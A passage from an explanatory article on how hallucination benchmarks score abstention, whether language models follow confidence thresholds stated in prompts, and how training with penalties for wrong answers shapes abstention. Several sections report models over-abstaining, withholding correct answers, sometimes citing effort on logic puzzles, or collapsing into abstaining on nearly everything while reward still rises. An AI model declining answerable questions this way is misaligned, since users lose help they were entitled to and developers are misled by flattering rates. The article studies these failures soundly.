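so c is about 58.5 and w about 4.5.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 58.5% |
| Wrong | 22% | 4.5% |
| Abstained or partly answered | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Wrong, as a share of correct and wrong answers | 24% | 7% |
| Score at L = 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score at L = 3 | 2 | 45 |
| Score at L = 9 | −130 | 18 |

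The two models tie at a penalty of about 0.54, so unlike the SimpleQA pair, they would swap ranks within a range of penalties that reasonable people might debate. Someone collecting ideas to check later might well prefer Fable 5.1, which answers more questions correctly. For a dose that nobody will check, a penalty of 9 or more seems more appropriate, and at that level Fable 5.1 scores far worse than a model that always abstains.

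### What the "hallucination rate" divides by

About 7% of Gemini 4 Carbon's answers are wrong, but a reader who sees its hallucination rate of 11% may well conclude that 11% are. This confusion can also make a model look better than it is. By the same formula, GPT-5-mini has a hallucination rate of 25% on SimpleQA (20.8 divided by 84.0), although 57% of the answers it gave were wrong. The rate for o4-mini is 97%.

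The unusual denominator leaves out the questions that a model got right, so the rate estimates how often a model makes something up when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis describes the rate as how often a model answers incorrectly when it should have refused or admitted to not knowing. A model with little knowledge can get a good rate by admitting when it doesn't know.

But the denominator also includes questions that the model could have answered correctly and didn't, so over-abstention lowers the rate. In the earlier 100-question example, the model that never abstains has a hallucination rate of 100%, since it gives a wrong answer to all 40 questions it doesn't get right. Abstaining when unsure lowers the rate to 17.5% (7 out of 40) without losing a correct answer. Abstaining readily lowers it to under 4% (2 out of 55), but gives 15 fewer correct answers and 5 fewer wrong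 ones than abstaining when unsure. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%.

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the October version of AA-Omniscience, at 4%. Its net score is outside the top three, so it is at most 46. With a 4% hallucination rate, that means it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. The scores can't show whether it withheld answers it knew.

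On an earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis reported a best accuracy of 57%, for GPT-5.5, and a lowest hallucination rate of 17%, for Grok 4.20. The October version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores, so the increase in the best accuracy from 57% to 68% probably understates the progress. Leaked questions don't seem to explain the scores, since 86 models scored almost the same on the public and private questions when the new version launched, with a mean difference of 0.2 points.

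The lowest hallucination rate fell from 17% to 4%, which suggests that at least one developer has worked on abstention while accuracy leaderboards were still common. This is weak evidence against the preprint's claim that separate hallucination tests can't do much on their own, though these figures don't link the fall to AA-Omniscience.

Artificial Analysis also runs its own version of a legal work test by the company Harvey, and this version penalizes errors differently. It gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the document meets every criterion. This gives a model a strong reason to leave a doubtful citation out of a good memo, because including it puts the whole memo's credit at risk. But a model that can't write a sound memo loses nothing by submitting a fabricated one, because declining the task also earns at most zero.

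### Telling the model the rule

In an OpenAI preprint, Kalai and colleagues propose that the main benchmarks become open rubrics, which state their scoring rule in the instructions. Even a test that keeps right-or-wrong scoring could do this by telling the model to make its best guess even when unsure.

Other researchers had penalized errors in hallucination tests, but most had left the penalty out of the instructions. The preprint names Wu and colleagues (2025) as a notable exception, because their "risk-informing" prompts stated it. The preprint also proposes adding the new instructions to established tests such as SWE-bench. It argues that abstaining lowers a model's scores on nearly every other test, so one more hallucination test won't make up for the loss. By contrast, a single test can cure a model of opening too many replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't affect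 its other scores. The 2025 AI Index, an annual report on the field, had already remarked that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction".

The *Nature* article tests the proposal on four frontier models and 4,326 questions, with and without a consistency check. Such checks work because a model that is guessing often changes its answer when asked again, so a system can compare the answers and abstain when they differ. In the preprint, for example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, although the researchers had told it to reply only if it knew.

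The consistency check reduced errors, but whether it raised or lowered a model's score depended on the rubric. Under a closed rubric that counted only correct answers, it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61. Under an open rubric, with the rule stated and a penalty of 1, it raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55. This directly supports the argument about incentives, because a developer who added the check would lower the model's score on an accuracy leaderboard and raise it on an open-rubric one.

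Without the check, stating the penalty did not make the models abstain often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Under the rule at L = 3, a model should have answered only when it was more than 75% confident, but less than 75% of each model's answers were correct. The models may have overestimated their chances of being correct, or they may have understood the rule but not followed it. Later tests of open rubrics have examined how models respond to a stated rule in more detail.

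A consistency check can't catch every error either, because a model may give the same wrong answer each time. According to the preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Since the model gave only two different wrong answers, a check that compared two of its responses could easily find that they matched and accept the error.

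Ideally, a model follows the threshold rule correctly at every stated threshold, which the preprint calls "behavioral calibration." A tester can check this by comparing correct and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability. This avoids awkward replies such as one that gives a particular birthday a 1 in 365 chance.

### When nobody states a threshold

One objection is that real users, such as a parent asking a chatbot about a child's fever, rarely state a confidence threshold or a penalty for wrong answers. A model could learn to abstain when it sees a scoring rule and keep guessing when it doesn't. It would then do well on open-rubric tests without being any safer for the parent.

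The preprint's answer is mainly practical, since it considers a penalty matched to each user's situation unworkable. If testers didn't state the penalty, developers would struggle to agree on what it should be, much as students might complain about losing marks under a rule they hadn't been told. Stating a threshold avoids that dispute. The preprint also acknowledges that sorting replies into correct, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, since a model can also hedge, omit details or ask a question. It argues that three categories are still better than two because they let the model abstain.

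This handles fairness between developers well, but it serves the parent less well. Whoever runs the service can partly fix that. The preprint suggests putting the threshold in the question or in the system message, which holds the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. In real use, a pharmacy could set a threshold of 0.95 for doses in its chatbot's system message, so the parent wouldn't need to think about it. A model that had learned to follow stated thresholds would be more useful to that pharmacy than one with a fixed level of caution.

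A general-purpose chatbot, unlike one deployed in a pharmacy, may get questions about a film title and a drug dose from the same person within five minutes, so it has to infer the stakes from each question. Open rubrics don't test this because they give the model the threshold. A test could leave the penalty unstated and vary it by subject, so that a wrong dose loses far more points than a wrong film title. Developers would argue about the penalties, as the preprint predicts, and the choice could decide which model ranks first. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon ranks ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with a penalty of 1 but would rank behind it with a penalty of 0.25.

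## Whether models follow a scoring rule stated in the prompt

An open rubric helps only if models follow it. The four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' *Nature* experiment abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough to outscore a program that never answers.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, lists three requirements for obeying a threshold. The model must be able to abstain, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. Suppose the babysitter's chatbot is told to name a dose only if it is more than 90% sure, and its answer of 7.5 mL is 85% likely to be right. It should abstain, but it may name the dose because it treats every question as one it has to answer. It may also overestimate its chance at 99%, and so follow the rule with a bad estimate, or correctly estimate 85% but never compare that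 with 90%. The babysitter reads "7.5 mL" in every case, but a developer would need a different fix for each.

An abstention is just as ambiguous. The chatbot may have compared 85% with 90%, or it may decline whenever a prompt mentions declining.

### Wording against threshold

Moon tested 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of its training). They came from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The 1,000 questions have short factual answers. Half come from the trivia collection TriviaQA and half from PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure. The prompt used Kalai and colleagues' wording, which asks the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below t and gives t points for abstaining. On 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain". These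 are the average abstention rates:

| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 is equivalent to a ninefold increase in the error penalty, but abstention fell slightly, by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it.

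Abstention had little room to rise from 93%, but it also didn't rise without the line, when it had plenty of room. Moon also tested eight other open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. With the line in place, four of them abstained on only 38 to 66% of questions, and the higher threshold raised their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

Rewording the prompt changed the abstention rate more than changing the threshold did. With the threshold at 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule gave abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A prompt with no threshold, which just asked the model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know, gave 55%.

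Without the "I abstain" line, all 12 checkpoints scored below zero at 0.75, where a wrong answer loses 3 points. Their losses ranged from 23 to 108 points per 100 questions. Some of this was because the models didn't know the answers. When Moon told them never to abstain, they got only 35 to 61% of the questions right, so a negative score doesn't by itself show that a model chose badly between answering and abstaining.

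### Checking for reversals

A tester can detect some failures to follow the rule without knowing the model's confidence in each answer. If a model declines a question at a threshold of 0.5, its confidence should be no higher than 0.5, so it should also decline at 0.9. Moon tested five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, without the "I abstain" line, and found that models declined at one threshold but answered at a higher one on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the released version of OLMo 3. A model with fixed confidence estimates could not do this while following the rule. But the stated threshold may change the estimates, or some decisions may be close to random, and the experiment can't exclude either.

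With the "I abstain" line, reversals fell to between 0.2 and 7.6% of questions. This drop does not by itself show that models follow the rule, because a model that abstains on every question never reverses a decision. Such a model could still be following the rule if it estimated that nearly all its answers were less than 50% likely to be right. For OLMo 3, that would mean estimates below 50% for 483 of 500 answers, and 32% of those 483 answers were right. The next question is whether better estimates would have identified the correct ones.

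### Giving the model the probability

Moon tested the comparison separately by supplying the estimate. On 50 questions, the prompt showed the model its own earlier answer, stated a probability (from 20 to 95%) that this answer was correct, gave the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain.

At 70%, for example, a model should answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. At 95%, it should answer at both thresholds. Moon measured how much more readily the models answered at the lower threshold than at the higher one when the rule requires a change, then subtracted the same difference for cases where it doesn't. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

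A model can also score well below 1 if its choices shift gradually around the right threshold, so it helps to check where the switch occurs. The released OLMo 3 became more likely to answer than to abstain at a probability of 0.55 when the stated threshold was 0.5, and at 0.68 when the threshold was 0.9. Its switch point therefore rose only about a third as much as the threshold. OLMo 3 relied mostly on the supplied probability, so its low score probably reflects trouble comparing that probability with the threshold. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the supplied probability, which makes their results harder to interpret.

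Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this test, scoring 0.46 and 0.31 on 20 questions. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention on ordinary questions by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, even with the "I abstain" line. So a model can be fairly good at comparing a given number with a threshold and still not do it for its own answers.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

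A developer can have the system, rather than the model, compare confidence with the threshold t. In Moon's version, the model always answers, and the system then asks it in a fresh prompt whether that answer is true or false. The system reads the probability the model assigns to "true", corrects it using questions with known answers, and shows the answer only if the corrected probability is above t. Raising t therefore can't increase the number of answers shown.

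Moon compared this external threshold with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions, fitting the correction on other questions from the same set. The points below are per 100 questions, with a penalty of 1, 3 and 9 points per error at the three thresholds.

| | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, "I abstain" line | 7% | 9% | 8% |
| Coverage, external threshold | 46% | 17% | 4% |
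| Accuracy of answers given, "I abstain" line | 82% | 84% | 81% |
| Accuracy of answers given, external threshold | 71% | 82% | 89% |
| Points, "I abstain" line | 5 | 3 | −5 |
| Points, external threshold | 18 | 5 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the models with the "I abstain" line withheld a large number of answers worth giving. The external threshold recovered many of them. Its advantage at 0.75 was within the margin of error, and at 0.9 it barely beat abstaining on everything. Perfect selection would score about 47 at every threshold, so even the better method misses most of the available points.

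The correction also depends on the questions used to fit it. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and lost about 26 points per 100. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too cautious, though it still clearly beat the "I abstain" line at 0.5. Applying the correction to a different set of questions doesn't change how the answers are ranked, but it makes the cut-off too low or too high. A pharmacy that calibrated its chatbot on questions about common medicines might therefore give too many answers about rare ones, even though its dashboard still showed a threshold of 0.75.

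The correction's effect also depends on the number of labelled questions used to fit it. For the released OLMo 3 at 0.75, a correction fitted on 100 labelled questions lost about 4 points per 100 questions, while one fitted on 200 gained about 2. Without any correction, the 12 checkpoints lost about 40 points on average.

Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 to make the comparison itself, using examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but this rose to more than 90% when Moon asked it to reply in a few words. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same request disrupted this pattern too.

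### Rewarding abstention or penalizing errors

A reward for abstaining can set the same confidence threshold for answering as a penalty for errors, but models seem to respond to the two differently. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested prompts containing a request for the model's confidence, the points for each outcome and five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the standard version, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and abstaining 0.4, so answering has the higher expected score when the chance of being correct is above 70%.

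After each abstention, the researchers made the model give its best guess. They could then calculate what share of its would-be errors the model withheld and what share of its would-be correct answers it still gave.

They then gave GPT-5 mini some extreme payoffs on PopQA. The threshold column below is calculated from the payoffs.

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays above | Errors withheld | Correct answers kept |
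|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never | 78% | 68% |

Multiplying the error penalty by 100 had almost no effect on GPT-5 mini, though it should have made the model withhold nearly every answer. Multiplying the abstention reward by 100 had a large effect, but the model was still far from maximizing its score. It gave more than two-thirds of its correct answers even though abstaining earned 40 times as much as a correct answer.

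This seems to conflict with Moon's result, since t in Kalai and colleagues' wording is itself a reward for abstaining. Moon suggests that the presence of a reward may matter more than its size. That could explain why going from 0.5 to 0.9 had no effect, although going from 0.4 to 40 clearly had one. The explanation is tentative, also because the models differ.

In Zong and colleagues' tests, a simple instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain cut the coverage of Llama 3 8B to 0.2%, which withheld every error but also more than 99% of the correct answers. With the full I-CALM prompt, the same model answered 45% of the questions, withheld 69% of its errors and kept 81% of its correct answers. For GPT-5 mini, removing the request for a stated confidence reduced coverage from 56% to 25%, and the abstentions separated wrong answers from correct ones less well. However, ranking GPT-5 mini's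 answers by stated confidence and keeping the same number from the top did slightly better than letting the model decide when to abstain.

### Confidence without a matching decision

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested a much wider range of penalties. Using their framework, RiskEval, they told ten models that a correct answer earned 1 point, "ABSTAIN" earned 0 and an error lost between 0.1 and 100 points. They also asked the models for a confidence figure. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Abstention stayed low and almost flat as the penalty rose, and so did the stated confidence. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise describes frontier models as "effectively penalty-blind" when the penalty is stated in the prompt.

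On GPQA, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 86% when the penalty for a wrong answer was 10 or more. At a penalty of 10, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 91%, and larger penalties raise that threshold. The model's choice to answer or abstain matched the choice implied by its stated confidence on only 16% of the questions. When Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to the stated confidence afterwards, the model's average score rose from clearly negative to about zero, roughly what a model gets for abstaining on every question.

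The prompt asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged guessing. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this with a second version that told models to abstain if their confidence was too low, but this change made almost no difference.

The conclusion that the models often know how uncertain they are holds better on GPQA than on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89% at high penalties, and its confidence was off by about 50 percentage points. Applying the threshold afterwards raised the scores of all ten models at those penalties, but all ten stayed below zero, because a threshold can't filter out wrong answers that a model gives with near certainty.

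### Confidence that does drive abstention

Other evidence suggests models do use some internal sense of confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned SimpleQA into a four-option multiple-choice test. They first recorded each model's confidence with no way to abstain, then added a fifth option for abstaining. For GPT-4o, the earlier confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its topic or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia.

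The researchers also changed Gemma 3 27B's internal activations directly. They subtracted its activations on 25 low-confidence questions from those on 25 high-confidence ones, then added the difference, or its reverse, while the model worked on new questions. Abstention ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence that confidence affects abstention, but the researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the best answer and the abstain option, so the added signal may partly represent a tendency to answer rather than confidence.

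In the last experiment, the prompt told each model to estimate its confidence silently, answer if it was above a stated threshold, and otherwise defer by choosing an option that meant asking an all-knowing model for help. GPT-4o deferred more as the threshold rose, but much too readily. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to defer as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. Moon notes that it deferred on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. Even a blind guess had a better than 10% chance of being right, so it should have answered all of them.

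Gemma 3 27B had the opposite problem, deferring on under 5% of questions with GPT-4o's prompt until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that made the model defer on every question at a threshold of 100%, so its response to the threshold depended on a prompt selected for that effect.

These findings may be compatible with RiskEval's, because confidence can influence which questions a model declines even when the stated rule has little influence on how many it declines. The prompts also differed. Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold and told the model to compare its confidence with it, whereas RiskEval gave only the penalty. The model had to work out that losing 10 points for a wrong answer means answering only when its confidence is above 91%.

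### Small open models and frontier models

Moon also ran the four released small models on 200 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, to compare them with Kalai and colleagues' results for frontier models. Unlike the frontier models, none of the small models abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75. At 0.75, the frontier models lost between 5 and 31 points per 100 questions, and the small models lost between 36 and 247. The comparison is rough because the question sets and graders differed. The frontier models, which include GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, are also about a year old, and newer ones may follow thresholds better.

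Large models don't always adjust how often they abstain when the threshold changes. OLMo 2 32B gained 33 points per 100 on Moon's main questions at a threshold of 0.75, a good score for an open model. But it abstained on 40% of questions at 0.5, 36% at 0.75 and 37% at 0.9. Testing only at 0.75 would have suggested that the model followed the rule.

### What a test of abstention should report

The released OLMo 3 abstained on 88% of those 200 SimpleQA questions at a threshold of 0.75 and answered the other 24 incorrectly. A safety report that gave only the abstention rate could make the model look admirably cautious.

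GPT-4o's abstentions were less extreme but also lost it many correct answers. When Kumaran and colleagues let it abstain without giving it a threshold, and warned it that some questions might have no correct answer, it abstained on 57% of them. Its wrong answers fell from 36 to 13 per 100 questions, but its correct ones fell from 64 to 30. This improves its score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.5 points.

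Moon therefore recommends reporting the abstention rate along with which questions the model answered and whether its decisions respond to the threshold. Testing the response to the threshold requires running the same questions at several thresholds and counting reversals. For example, a tester could give a medical chatbot the babysitter's question with a threshold of 0.5 and again with 0.96, and check whether the reply changes in the right direction.

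To test how well a model chooses which questions to answer, the tester can compare its selection with one of equal size based on confidence scores. If a model answers 40 questions out of 100, those answers should be at least as accurate as the 40 with the highest confidence scores. By this measure, when the prompt included the "I abstain" line, Moon's small models chose about as well as ranking by their own true-or-false scores did. Their main fault at a threshold of 0.5 was answering too few questions.

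All of these figures depend on how the grader recognizes an abstention. Without the "I abstain" line, Moon's judge model counted about 20% of replies as abstentions, but more than a third of those didn't say so in their first sentence. A simple program that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" found almost no abstentions by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 or SmolLM3. For one reasoning model, the judge counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the program counted 1%.

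## Training models with a reward for abstaining

Stating a penalty in the prompt changes models' behaviour so little that several research groups have built the penalty into training instead. Mohamadi, Wang and Li introduce one such method, Reinforced Hesitation, in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They first tested the effect of prompts alone on medical questions. They gave 11 models 1,273 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing exam questions, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The prompt stated either no penalty or a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and prompts with a penalty also included an instruction to maximize the expected score. No model abstained in any of the roughly 70,000 replies.

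The models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 25, even a model that got 6% wrong and the rest right would have a net score of −56 per 100 questions. The same models did sometimes abstain on harder questions. On GPQA, GPT-4o's abstentions rose from 5% with no penalty to 21% with a penalty of 100. On a school mathematics problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote in its reasoning that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then gave a wrong number. All 11 models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

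### How a three-way reward works

In reinforcement learning, a model answers each training question several times and a program scores the replies. Training then makes replies that scored above the average for that question more likely, and the others less likely. A right-or-wrong reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including abstaining. A three-way reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer.

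Suppose a model attempts a hard question eight times and gives one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. The last three columns show how far each kind of reply scores above or below the average.

| Reward | Average | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| Three-way, L = 1 | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The right-or-wrong reward discourages abstentions as much as errors. The three-way reward encourages abstentions on this question, but not on every question. If the model had given six correct answers, one wrong one and one abstention, the average reward would be 0.625, which is more than the reward for abstaining, so training would make abstaining less likely. *TruthRL* (2025) uses this reward with L fixed at 1. Training on human ratings can also discourage abstention if raters prefer confident answers.

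### What Reinforced Hesitation gains and loses

Reinforced Hesitation varies L and trains a separate model for each value. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and a 4-billion-parameter model on hard competition problems from the MATH collection. They also trained the smaller model on 25,600 questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical multiple-choice questions, and tested it on MedQA, which it had not seen. Every prompt allowed the model to abstain. They first trained the medical model briefly with a right-or-wrong reward so that it would learn the reply format.

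These are the results per 100 questions on MATH and MedQA:

| L in training | MATH correct | MATH wrong | MATH abstained | MedQA correct | MedQA wrong | MedQA abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 42.8 | 32.8 | 24.4 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 18.9 | 7.1 | 74.0 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 94.4 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | under 1 | under 1 | 99.5 |

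On MATH, a penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and lost less than one correct answer per 100 questions. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 was a much worse trade-off, losing 19 correct answers to avoid 2.5 errors. On MedQA, even the lowest penalty lost 10 correct answers to avoid 15 errors. With a penalty of 5, the model was very reliable when it answered, but it abstained on most questions.

Training with penalties raised the medical model's abstention rate, while stating a higher penalty in the prompt did not. Before penalty training, the model abstained on 6.6% of MedMCQA questions when the prompt stated a penalty of 1 and on 5.9% when it stated a penalty of 5. After training with those penalties, it abstained on 46% and 93%, respectively.

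The behaviour also carried over fairly well to MedQA. At penalties of 1, 2 and 5, the model's answers were correct 59%, 76% and 87% of the time on MedMCQA, and 57%, 73% and 86% of the time on MedQA. MedQA's questions are much longer (a median of 114 words, compared with 11), so the model had not simply learned to recognize one style of question. But both sets are multiple-choice medical exams, and a patient's message to a chatbot differs more from MedMCQA's questions than MedQA's questions do.

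To check whether the models abstained on the right questions, Mohamadi and colleagues gave the questions they had abstained on to the model trained without a penalty. The MedQA model trained with a penalty of 1 had abstained on 292 questions, and the unpenalized model got 36% of them right, compared with 52.5% overall. So the abstentions fell mostly on questions the model was likely to get wrong, but the roughly 105 that the unpenalized model got right may have been over-abstention.

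A model could earn this reward by learning which questions look hard, without getting better at judging whether its own answer is right. The logic puzzle results give some reason to suspect this. The prompt told the model to abstain if a puzzle seemed too complex or would take too long, and the model cited time or effort in 59% of the 44 abstentions that the researchers read. On one puzzle that the unpenalized model always solved, the model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 72% of attempts. Length is a reasonable guide to difficulty in logic puzzles but a poor one for a parent's question about medicine, where a six-word message can leave out the child's weight.

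### Passing on the questions a model declines

When one model abstains, the question can also be passed to another. Mohamadi and colleagues ordered their five MATH models from the highest penalty to the lowest, and passed each question along until one answered. This gave 90.0% correct answers with an average of 1.6 attempts per question. Taking the most common reply from 16 attempts by the unpenalized model gave 91.1%, with about ten times as many attempts.

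The last model in the line never abstains. Without it, 4.6 of every 100 questions end in an abstention. Adding it turns nearly all of those abstentions into 1.4 correct answers and 3.1 wrong ones, which lowers the score if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.46. In medicine, these questions are probably better sent to a clinician.

Asking the same model again has a similar drawback. On the logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 1 went from 77.5% correct with one attempt to 92.5% with up to 64, and its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. But wrong or malformed replies rose from 3% to 7%. A service that retries until it gets an answer will undo some of the caution from training.

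### When the penalty makes a model abstain on everything

A high penalty can teach a model to abstain before it has learned which questions to answer. After its warm-up, the medical model got 48% of MedMCQA questions right. For each penalty, the second column below shows the score per 100 questions that this model would get by answering everything, and the third shows the score it reached after training at that penalty.

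| L | Answers everything | After training | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | −56 | 5.6 | 0 |
| 5 | −212 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | −472 | about 0 | 0 |

At a penalty of 5, the model gains 212 points when it stops answering, and only another 1.6 when it learns to find the 7% of questions worth answering. It has to keep attempting questions to find them, and most early attempts lose points. None of the medical models reached the 91% accuracy that a penalty of 10 requires, even on the questions they chose to answer, so abstaining on nearly everything was close to the best they could do.

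On the logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 20 abstained on everything, so it scored zero. The model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 56 points per 100 puzzles when the researchers marked it with a penalty of 20. Around step 80 of training, this second model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles, but by step 300 it abstained on only 10%. A developer who wants a model for high-stakes use may therefore do better to train it with a lower penalty than the one that applies in use.

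Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a model can get stuck. Let a be the probability that the model answers, and m the average points it gets for answering. A small push on the model's tendency to answer changes its expected score in proportion to

a(1 − a)m

When a is 0.5, a(1 − a) is 0.25. When a is 0.0001, it is about 0.0001, so training has almost no effect on whether the model answers. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but its effect on the choice between answering and abstaining shrinks by the same factor.

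This would do no harm if the model abstained only on questions it gets wrong, but the model uses much of the same internal machinery to handle different questions. In one of the paper's simulations, the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half, with a penalty of 4.5 points for a wrong answer. Answering gains 0.45 points on average in the first half and loses 3.4 in the second. Because the losses outweigh the gains, the shared tendency to answer falls for both halves.

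Che and colleagues then produced the collapse in a real 1.5-billion-parameter model, tracking 500 factual questions it could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1 to below 0.01. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast, stayed that way for about 6,000 steps and then partly recovered, though that was a single run.

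The average reward rises throughout such a collapse, from a negative number towards zero, so a developer watching only the reward would think training was going well. The developer could detect the problem by measuring coverage on questions the model is known to answer correctly.

The experiment was set up to make collapse likely. The model had to choose between answering and abstaining with its first word, before any reasoning, and it lost points on the training questions if it answered them all. The medical models in Reinforced Hesitation also lost points if they answered everything, but those trained with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 kept answering some questions, perhaps because they could reason first.

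Another result in the paper concerns GRPO, a popular training method that takes the difference between each reply's reward and the group average, then divides it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If seven of eight attempts are abstentions and the eighth is wrong, the wrong answer is 2.65 standard deviations below average whether the penalty is 1 or 100. A correct answer in its place would be 2.65 above. So once answers become rare, any penalty has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Reinforced Hesitation used a variant of GRPO that skips this division.

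### Rewarding stated confidence

A separate model for each penalty is awkward for a service whose questions range from film titles to drug doses. Training one model with the penalty in the prompt has not worked well so far. When Mohamadi and colleagues tried it on MATH, abstention varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 for the separate models. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew a random threshold between 0 and 1 for each training question and stated it in the prompt. The threshold had no effect on their model, which abstained too often even when the threshold was 0.

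A likely reason is that a model that ignores the stated threshold is in effect trained on the average penalty. The penalty is 99 at a threshold of 0.99 and 999 at 0.999, so if thresholds are spread evenly up to 1, the average is infinite.

Wu and colleagues had more success when they left abstention out of training. The model always answers and states a confidence r, and the system withholds the answer if r is below a threshold. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − r)² and a wrong one loses r², so a wrong answer loses 0.81 points at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.04 at 0.2. The reward combines a point for correctness with the Brier score. This amounts to averaging over all thresholds, so one model can be used with any penalty for wrong answers.

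A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way on mathematics was about 40% accurate on 100 very hard competition problems when it answered all of them, compared with 36% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 29% before either kind of training. Its stated confidence also became a better guide to which answers were correct. The chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was 90%, compared with 79% after ordinary training.

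Wu and colleagues also tested the model on SimpleQA's factual questions without further training. Their description of the result as a transferable skill is partly true. The chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one rose from 56% to 70%, although the model could answer only 6% of the questions correctly. But the published figures imply that with a threshold of 0.5, it would still have given wrong answers to at least 40% of the questions, compared with about 80% before training.

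*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses the same kind of reward. It reports that calibration improved greatly without loss of accuracy, both on the kinds of question used in training and on other kinds, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea to confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

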